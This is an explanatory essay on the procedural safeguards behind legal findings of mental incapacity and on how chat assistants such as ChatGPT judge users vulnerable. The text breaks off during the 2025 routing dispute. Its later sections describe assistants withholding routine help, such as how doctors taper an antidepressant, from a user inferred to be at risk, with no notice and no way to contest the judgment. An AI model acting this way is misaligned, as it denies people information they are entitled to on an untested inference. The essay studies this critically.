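# The procedural safeguards behind findings of incapacity, and what chat assistants have in their place

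## What a finding of incapacity is and what it permits

In law and medicine, mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. An adult who has it may refuse an operation, give away savings or move in with someone the family distrusts, without having to explain why. A finding of incapacity is the conclusion that a person cannot make a particular decision at a particular time, and it lets someone else make that decision instead. Doctors, social workers, care staff and judges all make such findings. A wrong finding takes a choice away from someone entitled to make it, so the law requires safeguards, which are procedural steps that prevent, expose or correct mistakes. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT now make a looser judgment about the people who use them. If an assistant judges that a user is in crisis or not thinking clearly, it may hold back help that it would give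 to someone else.

### The test in England and Wales

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs findings of incapacity in England and Wales. It starts from a presumption of capacity, so an adult counts as able to decide until someone establishes otherwise. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court explained that whoever asserts incapacity must therefore prove it on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

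Clinicians can easily get the burden of proof backwards. In *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB*, the judge Peter Jackson (2014) heard the case of a 62-year-old woman with schizophrenia who was resisting the amputation of part of her leg. One psychiatrist had written that she was "unable to clearly show" that she had considered an option. Another wrote that "one needs to be certain of her capacity". Jackson remarked that such wording is hard to reconcile with the burden and standard of proof. The woman did not have to show anything, because the hospital trust had to prove that she lacked capacity.

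The presumption of capacity decides the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive, but it does not remove the need to gather evidence. *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026), from the commentary site Mental Capacity Law and Policy, reports a Court of Appeal ruling on the London borough of Haringey, which had assessed a man's care needs without assessing his capacity. The first judge thought the presumption entitled the council to do that. The Court of Appeal disagreed, ruling that where there is reason to doubt the capacity of someone whose care needs a council is assessing, a qualified professional must assess capacity before the council finishes.

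Another principle is that nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. According to *A Local Authority v JB*, someone who challenges a person's capacity loses if they cannot show that these steps were taken. A further principle is that an unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity. Jackson said that inferring incapacity from a bad choice allows "the tail of welfare to wag the dog of capacity". He saw a particular danger, in cases like the one before him, that doctors would regard a patient as capable only when she agreed with them.

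The Supreme Court set this rule among three possible approaches to capacity. An "outcome" approach judges people by what they decide. A "status" approach goes by category, such as age or diagnosis. The Act rejects both as proof of incapacity and takes a "function" approach, which looks at how the person arrives at the decision. A person is unable to decide if he or she cannot do any one of the following:

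- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision, by any means

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice and of not choosing. An explanation in simple language or pictures is enough if the person can follow it, and someone who remembers it only for a short time may still have capacity. The ability to "use or weigh" the information is the hardest to judge, because almost anyone who disagrees with a doctor can seem to have failed to weigh the doctor's advice. The courts have tried to keep the standard low. *A Local Authority v JB* rules out demanding a more refined analysis than people of full capacity typically carry out, and Jackson pointed out that indecision and avoidance are common ways of coping with a horrible choice.

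A person who cannot make a decision lacks capacity only if the inability is caused by an impairment of, or disturbance in, the functioning of the mind or brain, which may be temporary. The Supreme Court requires "a clear causative nexus" between the impairment and the inability. It also requires asking whether the person can make the decision before asking whether an impairment is the reason they cannot. Starting from the diagnosis would risk a return to the status approach.

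A finding of incapacity applies to one decision at one time. The statutory *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* (2007) gives the example of Paul, who has a severe head injury and a large compensation award. He can handle everyday spending but does not understand that the award has to pay for a lifetime of care, so the court appoints someone to manage the large sums and leaves him enough for daily needs and occasional treats. In another example, Mr Elliott, who is 87, is able to decide to go on living alone. Two months later he is in hospital with a broken leg, confused and depressed, and the staff have to assess again whether he can make that decision. Decisions should not be divided too narrowly, however. Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Capacity for Care Providers*, note that courts look at clusters of decisions, such as care, residence or contact with others,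 and not at whether someone has the capacity to decide to clean their teeth.

Outside court, the person who decides whether someone has capacity is usually the person proposing to act. Under the *Code of Practice*, a care worker judges whether a resident can agree to a bath, a district nurse whether she can consent to a new dressing, and the doctor proposing an operation whether the patient can consent to it. A psychiatrist may advise, but whoever will carry out the act makes the finding. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* describes the Code as out of date in significant ways and unrevised since 2007, and tells professionals to depart from it where later case law has superseded it. The Code's guidance on who assesses capacity, and when, still holds. In the Haringey case, the Court of Appeal told councils to comply with those paragraphs.

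American writers usually distinguish "capacity", which a clinician assesses, from "incompetence", which only a court can rule on. English judges are less strict about this distinction, and the Supreme Court in *A Local Authority v JB* used "competence" and "capacity" to mean the same thing.

### What the finding unlocks

Once a person lacks capacity for a decision, someone else may make it, and must make it in the person's best interests. The Act lists steps for working out what those interests are but does not define the term. The decision-maker must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity and when, encourage the person to take part, and take account of the person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values. They must also consult carers and others interested in the person's welfare, where practicable, and consider whether a less restrictive option would serve the purpose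 as well.

So a finding of incapacity does not mean that medical advice settles the decision. *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (Jackson, 2015) concerned a 73-year-old man who would die, perhaps within days, unless surgeons amputated his infected foot. Mr B had schizophrenia, heard the voices of angels and of the Virgin Mary, and lacked capacity to decide. The hospital trust asked for permission to operate, and the Official Solicitor, who represented Mr B, supported the operation. Jackson, the judge, spent over an hour with Mr B at his bedside and refused permission. He wrote that incapacity is not an "off-switch" for a person's rights and freedoms, and that the wishes of someone who lacks capacity should not automatically be given less weight.

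Another court reached the opposite result in 2026. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Responding appropriately to the physical health needs of those with mental health conditions* (2026) describes CG, a 59-year-old man with schizophrenia and a large pituitary tumour, who was sure that he had no tumour and that new glasses would cure his trouble. The judge, Theis, authorised surgery, reasoning that CG's incapacity should not leave him worse off than anyone else who needed this standard treatment. The two rulings are compatible because CG's refusal rested on a false belief about whether he was ill, while Mr B's expressed beliefs and values he had held for so long that Jackson thought it meaningless to imagine him without them. That distinction will not settle every case, since a delusion can also last for decades.

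A finding of incapacity does not remove every limit on what others may do. Nobody can consent to sex on another person's behalf. If the patient made a valid advance decision refusing the treatment while still capable, that refusal stands. If the patient appointed an attorney for health decisions, the attorney may be the proper decision-maker rather than the doctor. The Act allows restraint only where the person using it reasonably believes it necessary to prevent harm to the patient, and where it is proportionate to that harm. Confinement serious enough to count as a deprivation of liberty needs separate legal authority.

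### One patient, from first doubt to decision

Mrs Kerr, an invented patient, is 76 and has early dementia. A scan shows a swelling in the main artery of her abdomen, which could burst and kill her. A surgeon recommends repairing it, but she says no.

So far nothing calls Mrs Kerr's capacity into question. Many people refuse this operation, and like them she is presumed to have capacity. A diagnosis of dementia does not remove that presumption. Then a nurse mentions that Mrs Kerr has been saying the scan belongs to the woman in the next bed. The surgeon now has reason to doubt her capacity and may not rely on the presumption alone.

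The first safeguard is support. Mrs Kerr is clearer in the mornings, so the surgeon comes back at ten o'clock with a drawing of the artery, and her daughter is there to help. He explains why he is asking and goes through the choices again, including leaving the artery alone. The *Code of Practice* warns against questions that need only a yes or no, so he asks her to put the matter in her own words and asks again a few minutes later.

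Suppose she answers that she knows the thing might burst and kill her, but that she has had enough of hospitals. The inquiry into her capacity ends there, and she goes home even if the surgeon thinks she is being foolish.

Suppose instead that she correctly explains what a burst artery would do, remembers it, and repeats that this is somebody else's artery. She can understand and retain the information but apparently cannot use it, because she does not believe that it concerns her. Before concluding this, the surgeon looks for collateral history, which is evidence from outside the interview: her records, what the ward staff have seen, and what her daughter can say about how she has been making decisions at home. The daughter badly wants the operation to go ahead, but that wish does not count towards the assessment of capacity.

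The surgeon tells Mrs Kerr his conclusion, and she is indignant. She is entitled to challenge it, and the Code expects him to give her his reasons and objective evidence for them. He also asks for a second opinion from a psychiatrist who had no part in the first assessment. The psychiatrist examines her afresh, agrees that she cannot use the information, and attributes this to the dementia, which establishes the causal link. The surgeon still makes the finding. He records in her notes which decision was in question, what he told her and how, what she said, and what he concluded. Ruck Keene and colleagues prefer to call this document a record, because "completing a capacity assessment" suggests ticking boxes on a form, when the assessment is the thinking that came before it.

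He now has to work out what is in her best interests. Mrs Kerr has appointed no attorney and made no advance decision. Because she has dementia, it is unrealistic to wait for her to recover capacity, although waiting would have been the obvious course if a temporary infection had confused her. If she had no family or friends to consult, the Code would require an independent mental capacity advocate for major treatment. But she has a daughter, who tells him that her mother has dreaded general anaesthetics for thirty years and once put off a hip replacement because of it. He gives that fear weight because it predates the illness, and proposes a less intrusive repair, through the groin and under local anaesthetic. Mrs Kerr grumbles that they are treating the wrong woman, but lets them go ahead.

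If she had fought it, or if her daughter and the surgeon had been unable to resolve a disagreement, the matter could have gone to the Court of Protection, which decides such disputes. CG's case went to that court because of how much restraint his surgery would need.

### Being right, and having the right to decide

By the end of this story, the surgeon has two things that are easily confused: a view about Mrs Kerr that is probably correct, and authority, which here means a right to have his judgment replace hers.

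The surgeon can be right about the treatment without having the authority to decide on it. In the case of the 62-year-old woman, a consultant surgeon named Jack Collin testified that a below-knee amputation was the only sensible clinical decision. Jackson summarised the evidence as being that any surgeon in the land would give that advice, "but she does not have to take it". If she had capacity, the decision was hers, however good the advice was. Being right about capacity doesn't give someone the authority to decide either. The psychiatrist who examined Mrs Kerr may understand her mind better than the surgeon does, but only advises.

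A person can also have the authority to make a decision that turns out to be wrong. Mrs Kerr might have done better without any repair, but the surgeon still acted lawfully, because the Act protects those who take reasonable steps and act on a reasonable belief. His authority comes from his role and from what he did before operating, and it covers only this operation, not where she lives or what happens to her savings.

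A chat assistant can make a judgment that resembles the surgeon's first doubt. For example, a user who has taken an antidepressant for two years might ask how people usually come off it, and add that she has slept badly and that nothing seems worth the effort lately. The assistant infers that she is at risk. It gives her a crisis line and suggests she see her doctor, but leaves out how doctors reduce the dose in stages, which it would have explained to another user. This is a restricting judgment: an assistant's inference that a user is vulnerable or not deciding well, when it leads the assistant to withhold, alter or redirect help. Expressing concern alongside the full answer would not count, because it restricts nothing. A rule against discussing dose reduction with anybody would not count either, because it involves no judgment about her.

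The assistant may well be right that she is in danger, and a careful friend might have worried about the same two remarks. But it has tested none of the four abilities, and feeling low does not show that she lacks any of them. It also has not prevented her from making the decision, as the surgeon prevented Mrs Kerr. She still has the tablets and can stop taking them tonight, but she has not read how to do it gradually.

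## Why courts require procedure even of honest experts, and how much

Mrs Kerr's surgeon was honest, competent and probably right, but he was still legally expected to explain himself, talk to her daughter and keep a record. These steps take time that staff on a busy ward may not have. In 1997 a hospital in Surrey omitted most formal procedures for a patient its staff had known for decades. The resulting litigation led to the leading European ruling on why good intentions are not enough.

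### H.L. and Bournewood Hospital

*H.L. v. the United Kingdom*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2004, concerned an autistic man, born in 1949, who cannot speak. H.L. had been in Bournewood Hospital's care for over thirty years when it let him move in with paid carers, Mr and Mrs E, on a trial basis in 1994. On 22 July 1997, at his day centre, he began punching his own head and banging it against a wall. Staff could not reach Mr and Mrs E. A local doctor sedated him, and he was later moved to the hospital's behavioural unit, physically supported by two nursing assistants.

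H.L.'s psychiatrist, Dr M, had looked after him since 1977. She considered detaining him under the Mental Health Act 1983, which governs compulsory psychiatric treatment in England and Wales, but decided against it because he was "quite compliant" and had not tried to run away. She later said that she would certainly have detained him if he had resisted. He therefore became an "informal patient", with no time limit on his stay and no access to the tribunal that hears detained patients' cases.

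Dr M asked Mr and Mrs E to stay away at first, partly so that H.L. would not expect to go home with them after each visit. By September she was recommending weekly visits, but relations had worsened and the couple had consulted lawyers. Mr and Mrs E first saw him on 2 November, more than three months after he was admitted.

The High Court rejected H.L.'s claim in early October. On 29 October the Court of Appeal indicated that he would win, because the hospital was detaining him without using the 1983 Act. The same day the hospital used a 72-hour holding power, and two days later it detained him for treatment on the certificates of two doctors. His lawyers could now apply to the tribunal, and legal aid paid for independent psychiatrists, who reported on 27 November that his condition no longer justified detention. He returned to Mr and Mrs E eight days later.

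The formal safeguards probably hastened his release, but they may not have been the only cause. The hospital's own team had decided he was settled enough to go home. A psychiatrist who saw him in August, at his carers' request, had recommended that he stay in the unit for further assessment.

In 1998 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled for the hospital. Three of the five judges thought that H.L. had never been detained. Lord Steyn called the suggestion that he was free to go "a fairy tale", but agreed with the others that the hospital's actions were justified by the common-law doctrine of necessity, which allowed others to act for a person who could not decide, provided they did what a reasonable person would do in his best interests. Steyn was unhappy with the result because it left patients like H.L. with none of the 1983 Act's protections. The Mental Health Act Commission,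 a watchdog, estimated that counting such patients as detained would add 22,000 to the number detained on any given day.

The European Court of Human Rights saw it differently in 2004. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects physical liberty, and the judges held that the United Kingdom had breached it. They did not find that the doctors were wrong. They accepted that H.L. had a mental disorder serious enough to warrant confinement for the whole period, and nobody disputed that the staff had acted in good faith. The breach lay in the lack of fixed rules. At paragraph 120 the judges identified what was missing:

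- rules on who could propose admission, for what reasons and on what kind of medical assessment
- a stated purpose, such as assessment or treatment
- limits on time, treatment or care
- a duty to keep checking that the disorder still warranted detention
- a representative who could object and make applications for the patient

Paragraph 121 explains why good faith does not fill these gaps. The hospital's staff had taken full control of a vulnerable man on the basis of their own assessments, which they carried out when they saw fit. Borrowing Steyn's words, the judges said that procedural safeguards exist to protect people against "misjudgments and professional lapses". An honest doctor can still make mistakes, and being honest will not help her notice them, so someone else has to be in a position to do so. H.L. could not speak, and Dr M had, for clinical reasons, asked Mr and Mrs E, the people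 most likely to contradict her, to keep away.

Whether she made a mistake is still debatable. Independent assessors working for the Health Service Commissioner, the ombudsman for such complaints, later thought the admission "probably unavoidable" but found it hard to see why H.L. had not gone home the next day. The European judges gave this view limited weight because the Commissioner had no power to review clinical decisions and had looked at wider welfare concerns, and their own reasoning did not depend on the outcome being wrong.

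The government's fallback argument was that H.L. could always have asked a court to review his detention afterwards. The judges answered that Article 5 separately requires rules controlling how people are detained and a later review of whether the detention is lawful, so the availability of review does not excuse a lack of rules.

### A hearing without the person

Bournewood had almost no formal procedure. In *Shtukaturov v. Russia*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2008, there had been a court hearing, but Pavel Shtukaturov, a young man from St Petersburg with a history of mental illness, did not know about it. The district court declared him legally incapable in December 2004. This was a much broader measure than a finding of incapacity under the English Act, because it covered his legal affairs in general and had no end date.

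His mother became his guardian, and in November 2005 she had him admitted to a psychiatric hospital against his will. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Mental Illness, Legal Capacity and Human Rights* explains that Russian law classed the admission as voluntary because his guardian had consented to it. From December the hospital barred him from contact with his lawyer. He tried to contest the finding that he lacked capacity, but the district court refused to consider his petition on the ground that, because of that finding, only his guardian could act for him.

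The European judges unanimously found that Russia had breached his rights to a fair hearing and to respect for private life. According to MDAC, the advocacy centre whose lawyer he had engaged, they held that mental illness alone could not justify stripping a person of all legal capacity, and faulted Russian law for offering no measure more tailored to the individual. They also objected that the person under guardianship could not challenge the guardianship. Telling someone about a hearing takes very little effort, and without that notice a right to attend, to bring evidence or to appeal is of no use.

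### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

Neither ruling says how much procedure is enough. The best-known method for deciding comes from a dispute about money. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court heard the case of George Eldridge, whose disability benefits a government agency had stopped after reading medical reports and his written reply. He could have a full hearing, but only after the payments ended. He argued that the constitutional guarantee of due process entitled him to one beforehand. The Court disagreed, and set out three factors to weigh in such cases:

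- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any additional safeguard
- the government's interest, including the expense and administrative burden of the additional safeguard

On the first factor, the justices thought that losing disability benefits usually caused less hardship than losing welfare payments, because people did not have to be poor to qualify for disability benefits. Six years earlier, the justices had required a hearing before welfare payments could be stopped. On the second factor, they thought that the decision rested mainly on standard medical reports, so letting Eldridge speak in person would add little. The third factor also weighed against him, since every claimant in his position would want a hearing and would keep receiving payments until then.

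Lawyers with a taste for economics often compress the test into an inequality, which the Court itself did not write. Add a safeguard when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the probability of a wrong decision without the safeguard, p₁ the probability with it, L the loss from a wrong decision, and C the cost of the safeguard.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to require a second opinion before non-urgent surgery on patients like Mrs Kerr. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a surgeon assessing alone wrongly finds incapacity in 10 of every 100 such patients, and a psychiatrist's second opinion reduces this to 4. The hospital values the harm of operating on a capable person who had refused at £20,000. The second opinion is then worth 0.06 × £20,000, or £1,200 per patient. If it costs £400, the hospital should require it. A third opinion that reduced the errors from 4 to 3 would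 be worth only £200, so if it also cost £400, the hospital should stop at two.

The same calculation explains why a care worker may judge alone whether a resident can agree to a bath. If a wrong finding about the bath does £500 worth of harm, the second opinion is worth £30 but still costs £400. When C is close to zero, as it is for telling someone what has been decided about them, almost any reduction in error justifies the step, for a surgeon or a chat assistant.

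The simple version leaves out cases in which the psychiatrist overturns a correct finding, and a patient who cannot weigh the risk goes home with a dangerous artery. Suppose this happens in 2 of every 100 cases. If the average loss is again £20,000, these mistakes reduce the benefit of the second opinion by £400, leaving £800, so it is still worth having. If the average loss is £60,000, because some of these arteries burst, the benefit disappears.

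A bigger difficulty is that nobody has the real numbers. Measuring how often assessors are wrong would require a way to establish a patient's true capacity without relying on assessors. L is even harder to estimate, because there is no market price for undergoing surgery after refusing it, and the figure will usually come from the institution that has to pay for the safeguard. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, objected in 1976 that the *Mathews* test treats procedure purely as a means to accuracy. People may also be owed a hearing as a matter of dignity, even if it doesn't change the outcome.

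The European judges found a breach in H.L.'s case without finding an error, which seems to support Mashaw. But a defender of the *Mathews* formula could reply that a hospital's rules cover every patient it admits and should be judged by their error rate across all of them, so H.L.'s own result proves little. A firmer difference is that a court applying the *Mathews* test can decide that no extra procedure is needed, as it did for Eldridge, while Article 5 sets a minimum that a government cannot escape by pleading expense. Above that minimum, the formula is a reasonable way to think about whether another safeguard is worth having.

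### A panel or a judge

American courts have disagreed about who should check a psychiatrist who wants to medicate someone by force. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), Walter Harper, a prisoner in Washington State, objected to being forced to take antipsychotic drugs. Prison policy allowed this if he had a mental disorder and was gravely disabled or likely to cause serious harm. A psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official made the decision, and none of them could be currently involved in his treatment. Harper got notice of the hearing and of the reasons for the proposed treatment. He could attend, call witnesses, question staff and have help from a lay adviser. He could then appeal to the head of the institution, and after that to the courts.

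The US Supreme Court applied the *Mathews* factors and accepted the panel by six votes to three. The majority thought a prisoner's interests might be better served if doctors rather than a judge decided about medication. Justice Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that the panel members worked in the same institution as the doctors whose decisions they reviewed, and that those doctors might in turn review theirs.

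New York's highest court had ruled the other way in *Rivers v. Katz* (1986), a case about patients committed to psychiatric hospitals who refused the same kind of drugs. The hospitals already had a system of internal medical review. The court held, under the state constitution, that committing people to hospital does not show that they cannot decide about treatment. It also held that, outside an emergency, a judge must determine whether they can. The patient gets a lawyer, and the state must prove incapacity by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities required by English courts. If the judge finds that the patient lacks capacity, the judge must still consider whether the proposed treatment is right for this patient and whether something less intrusive would do.

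The two decisions do not formally conflict, because they interpret different constitutions and the prison in *Harper* did not have to show incapacity. It relied instead on the prisoner's disorder and the danger or disability that came with it. But the decisions rest on different ideas of where mistakes come from. A second psychiatrist is well placed to catch a wrong diagnosis or a bad choice of drug. If the likelier error is that colleagues trust each other too readily, or that everyone on the ward reads a refusal as a symptom, another psychiatrist from the same building may well repeat it. Findings of incapacity seem especially prone to this second kind of error, since the question often arises only because the patient has disagreed with a doctor.

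### Emergencies and interim periods

The harm from delay has to be counted too. If waiting two days for a psychiatrist added a one per cent chance that Mrs Kerr would die, and the hospital valued a life at £2 million, the expected loss from waiting would be £20,000, far more than a second opinion could be worth on the earlier figures. The law usually lets people act on weaker evidence for a short time, then requires the fuller procedure. England and Wales have several such powers.

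| Power | When someone may use it | Limit | What must follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse's holding power, Mental Health Act | A psychiatric in-patient is about to leave, and no doctor can come in time | 6 hours | A doctor decides whether to hold the patient for longer |
| Doctor's holding power, same Act | The doctor in charge of an in-patient reports that an application to detain ought to be made | 72 hours | Detention on two doctors' recommendations, or release from the hold |
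| Urgent authorisation, Mental Capacity Act | A hospital or care home needs to confine someone before an assessment can take place | 7 days, with one extension of up to 7 more | A full assessment arranged by the local authority |
| Section 4B, Mental Capacity Act | Someone needs life-sustaining treatment, or care to prevent serious deterioration | Until the court decides | An application to the court |
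| Section 48, Mental Capacity Act | A court application is under way and the matter cannot wait | Until the court decides | A final ruling on capacity |

Section 48 is the clearest example of the standard of proof dropping. The Court of Protection may make an interim order if the matter falls within its powers, acting without delay is in the person's best interests, and there is "reason to believe" that the person lacks capacity. Because reason to believe is less than proof, the order does not decide whether the person has capacity, and the presumption that they do still applies at the final hearing.

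If Mrs Kerr's artery began to leak at three in the morning and she lost consciousness, her surgeon could operate without first consulting a psychiatrist or talking at length with her daughter. The limits on his authority would not change, and a valid advance refusal of the operation would still bind him.

In practice, the problem is that the arrangement outlasts the emergency. Hardly anyone disputed that 22 July 1997 was an emergency for H.L., and Lord Goff relied on that in his judgment for the hospital. But H.L. stayed for four and a half months, and no rule required anyone to check in August whether the reasons from July still applied. The main recommendation of the Commissioner's assessors was that admissions to the unit be "strictly time-limited".

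### Who counts as detained: the ruling of June 2026

Parliament responded to H.L.'s case by adding the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards to the 2005 Act. They require an independent assessment before a hospital or care home may confine someone who lacks capacity to agree to it. In other places, such as supported housing, the Court of Protection must authorise the confinement. These protections cover only people "deprived of liberty" in the sense of Article 5, so who receives them depends on how courts define that phrase.

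In *Cheshire West* (2014), a majority of the UK Supreme Court adopted what Lady Hale called an "acid test". A person who lacked capacity to agree to where they lived was deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. It made no difference whether they were content or the arrangement was kind and homely. The test was easy to apply and covered a very large number of people. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) reports 365,000 requests for authorisation in the previous year, compared with an original official estimate of 21,000.

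On 2 June 2026 seven justices unanimously overruled that decision in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (UK Supreme Court, 2026), which lawyers call AGNI. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to tell practitioners that people who lack capacity can still consent to confinement by showing that they are happy with it. The Attorney General asked whether the minister had the power to do so, and the Court said he did.

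Courts now assess the whole situation instead of applying the acid test. They consider the type of restriction, how long it lasts, its effects on the person and how staff carry it out, and no single factor is decisive. In difficult cases they compare the person's circumstances with imprisonment in a cell. Living somewhere relatively normal counts against finding a deprivation of liberty, and in borderline cases a caring purpose may too. In the 2014 case, the majority found that two sisters, known as MIG and MEG, had both been deprived of liberty. The 2026 Court thought that neither had been, because both were happy where they lived and their homes were as normal as their needs allowed.

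The Court's ruling on consent is harder to reconcile with the rest of capacity law. Under the 2005 Act, nobody can consent to something they lack the capacity to decide. But the Court held that "valid consent" in Article 5 is a separate idea. Someone who has a basic awareness of their living arrangements, and can communicate whether they are happy with them, may give or withhold consent through their wishes and feelings. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* reproduces the Court's qualification that nobody should infer consent where there is "serious doubt". Compliance is also weaker evidence of consent if the person is taking sedatives that could suppress an objection.

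Lady Hale's majority had worried that vulnerable people would lose regular reviews and an independent person to speak for them if their care was not classed as detention. The 2026 Court called this worry understandable but not a good reason to widen the definition of detention. Lord Sales and Lady Simler wrote, in passages quoted by Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*, that the approach "puts the cart before the horse". They thought that other laws and Convention rights could protect these people, and that it was disrespectful to ignore the views of everyone who lacks capacity because some cannot express any.

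Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society, which had intervened in the case, called the ruling *'The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation'* in the title of a joint statement published by Mind. They argue that independent checks, advocacy and automatic legal aid expose abuse in closed institutions. They fear that staff will mistake passivity for consent, including in people who have never known a less restricted life. Their barrister, Oliver Lewis, told the International Bar Association's *Rule of law* that others may misread people who communicate without words, and that some residents may be too frightened of those they depend on to say what they want.

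Mental Health Law Online's *AGNI summary* notes that Buckinghamshire Disability Service called the three charities' reaction "kneejerk" and thought it too early to say whether disabled people would gain or lose.

The charities also had a legal argument, which 39 Essex Chambers sets out. The European cases on valid consent concerned people who, like Shtukaturov, had lost all legal capacity. When the European judges said that such a person might still understand his own situation, they were correcting an overly broad label, and in Shtukaturov's case this meant taking seriously his objection to being in hospital. The principle of listening to the person is the same, but the Supreme Court has extended it to people whom an assessor has specifically found unable to decide about their care, and for them it will often remove protection.

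The Court seems right on the narrow point of definition. A person's need for a safeguard does not show that anyone has detained them, and a definition that expanded to cover everyone with that need would eventually include everybody in care. But whether a resident counts as detained now depends heavily on whether they are content, and the first people to judge that will usually be the staff whose conduct the safeguards would have examined. Dr M made the same kind of judgment in 1997 when she noted that H.L. was compliant. H.L. would probably still count as detained today, given the sedation, the close observation and the months without seeing his carers, but a quieter man in a pleasant care home might not.

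The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) tries to deal with this in its guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*. It tells staff not to treat compliance as consent and to ask how they know what the person understands and wants. Finding out may take several visits, a search of the care notes and conversations with family. Trying to leave or pushing staff away counts as a sign of objection. Staff should refer doubtful cases to the local authority or the Court of Protection. Existing authorisations may stay in place until someone reviews them.

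This works only if staff are in doubt. In *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "deprivation of liberty"*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) asked ministers in July how the system would guard against poor or rushed assessments of consent. It also pointed out that Article 5 is a minimum, so Parliament could provide more protection. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI resources* records a government reply in September and further questions from the committee. The site's author, who acted for the Attorney General in the case, writes that the Court relied considerably on safeguards elsewhere in the law, and suggests that people worried by the ruling work on improving them.

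Those safeguards are substantial on paper, and the 2005 Act's ordinary limits on restraint still apply. But 39 Essex Chambers points out that fewer people will have a representative, legal aid without a means test, or an independent assessment of their best interests.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) describes an early test, *Re PK & MK*, which concerned twin sisters who lived together under close supervision and appeared content. The judge, Burrows, found that they were not deprived of their liberty, then considered what the Article 8 right to private life required instead. A barrister, Ms Kelly, argued that a local authority that imposes the restrictions should not be the only judge of whether they remain proportionate. Burrows rejected this argument so far as it called for someone independent of the state. He thought existing statutory duties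 of care planning, review and advocacy largely met the concern, although many of those duties fall on the local authority itself.

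## How chat assistants judge users vulnerable and restrict them

In the cases so far, anyone who objected could name the person who had made the judgment, whether Dr M, Mrs Kerr's surgeon or a judge. When a chat assistant withholds something, the cause may be the language model that writes the reply, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories), or software that picks which model will answer. Most of the public detail concerns ChatGPT, because OpenAI, its developer, has published several accounts of these systems since August 2025.

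### From message to restriction

The woman who asked how people come off antidepressants also mentioned that she was sleeping badly. The model receives her message along with the rest of the conversation. Training has already made some replies more likely than others after text like hers, so the model does not have to conclude separately that she is at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company builds "taxonomies", detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and what a good or bad reply would be, and uses them to train and measure the model. The company had also revised its written guidance so that models would attend more closely to indirect signals of suicide risk. Her remarks about sleep and effort could count as such signals.

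A classifier may then check the reply. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and for people who have not logged in. The errors it reports are cases where a classifier underestimated how serious something was, and OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds to catch more of these cases. Lowering a threshold usually also blocks more replies to people who are in no danger.

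Since May 2026, ChatGPT can also take earlier chats into account. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about previous conversations. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT may then withhold details or steer the user towards something safer.

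Suppose the woman writes on Monday that she has thought about taking all her tablets at once. On Thursday, in a new chat, she asks only how doctors reduce the dose. The question is routine on its own, but a model given a summary of Monday's chat may leave out the schedule. A pharmacist who remembered Monday's message might also hesitate. But the summary may be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but the average doesn't show how many were badly mistaken. OpenAI describes no way for users to read or correct them.

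### What the user notices and can undo

Some restrictions are trivial and some are not, and the lighter ones are not always easier to notice.

| What changes | Does the user know? | Can the user undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A crisis line or a reminder to take a break | Yes | The user can ignore it |
| A softened or partial answer | Not unless the assistant mentions the omission | The user can ask again, after realising that something is missing |
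| A refusal, or a reply that a classifier blocks | The user sees that there is no answer, but not necessarily why | The user can reword the request |
| Routing, which passes the conversation to another model | In ChatGPT in September 2025, only on asking | The user's own choice of model did not prevent it |
| A safety summary that affects later chats | OpenAI describes no notice | OpenAI describes no way to remove it |
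| An ended conversation | Yes | The user can usually start another |

Giving a crisis line number counts as a restricting judgment only when it replaces part of the answer. Partial answers have become more common by design. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", a training method that teaches the model to give a partial or high-level answer where more detail could be unsafe. This is gentler than a refusal and usually more useful, but a refusal at least sends the woman to a pharmacist, while a vague answer may leave her thinking there is nothing more to know about stopping the tablets.

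Ending the conversation is the most severe restriction, and developers mostly do not intend it for people in distress. In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, but instructed them not to do so when someone might be at imminent risk of self-harm. OpenAI's human reviewers can ban accounts, but under the policy it described, they review people planning to harm others.

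A model can also pull back from a user without ending the conversation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of suicide risk, which is the opposite of what clinical advice recommends. The paper warns that people may feel dismissed or abandoned, and that this may discourage them from seeking help elsewhere.

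### The routing dispute of September 2025

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The change would apply "regardless of which model a person first selected" (quoted in Reece, 2025). Reece, a software developer, thought it was a good idea and wished it had come sooner.

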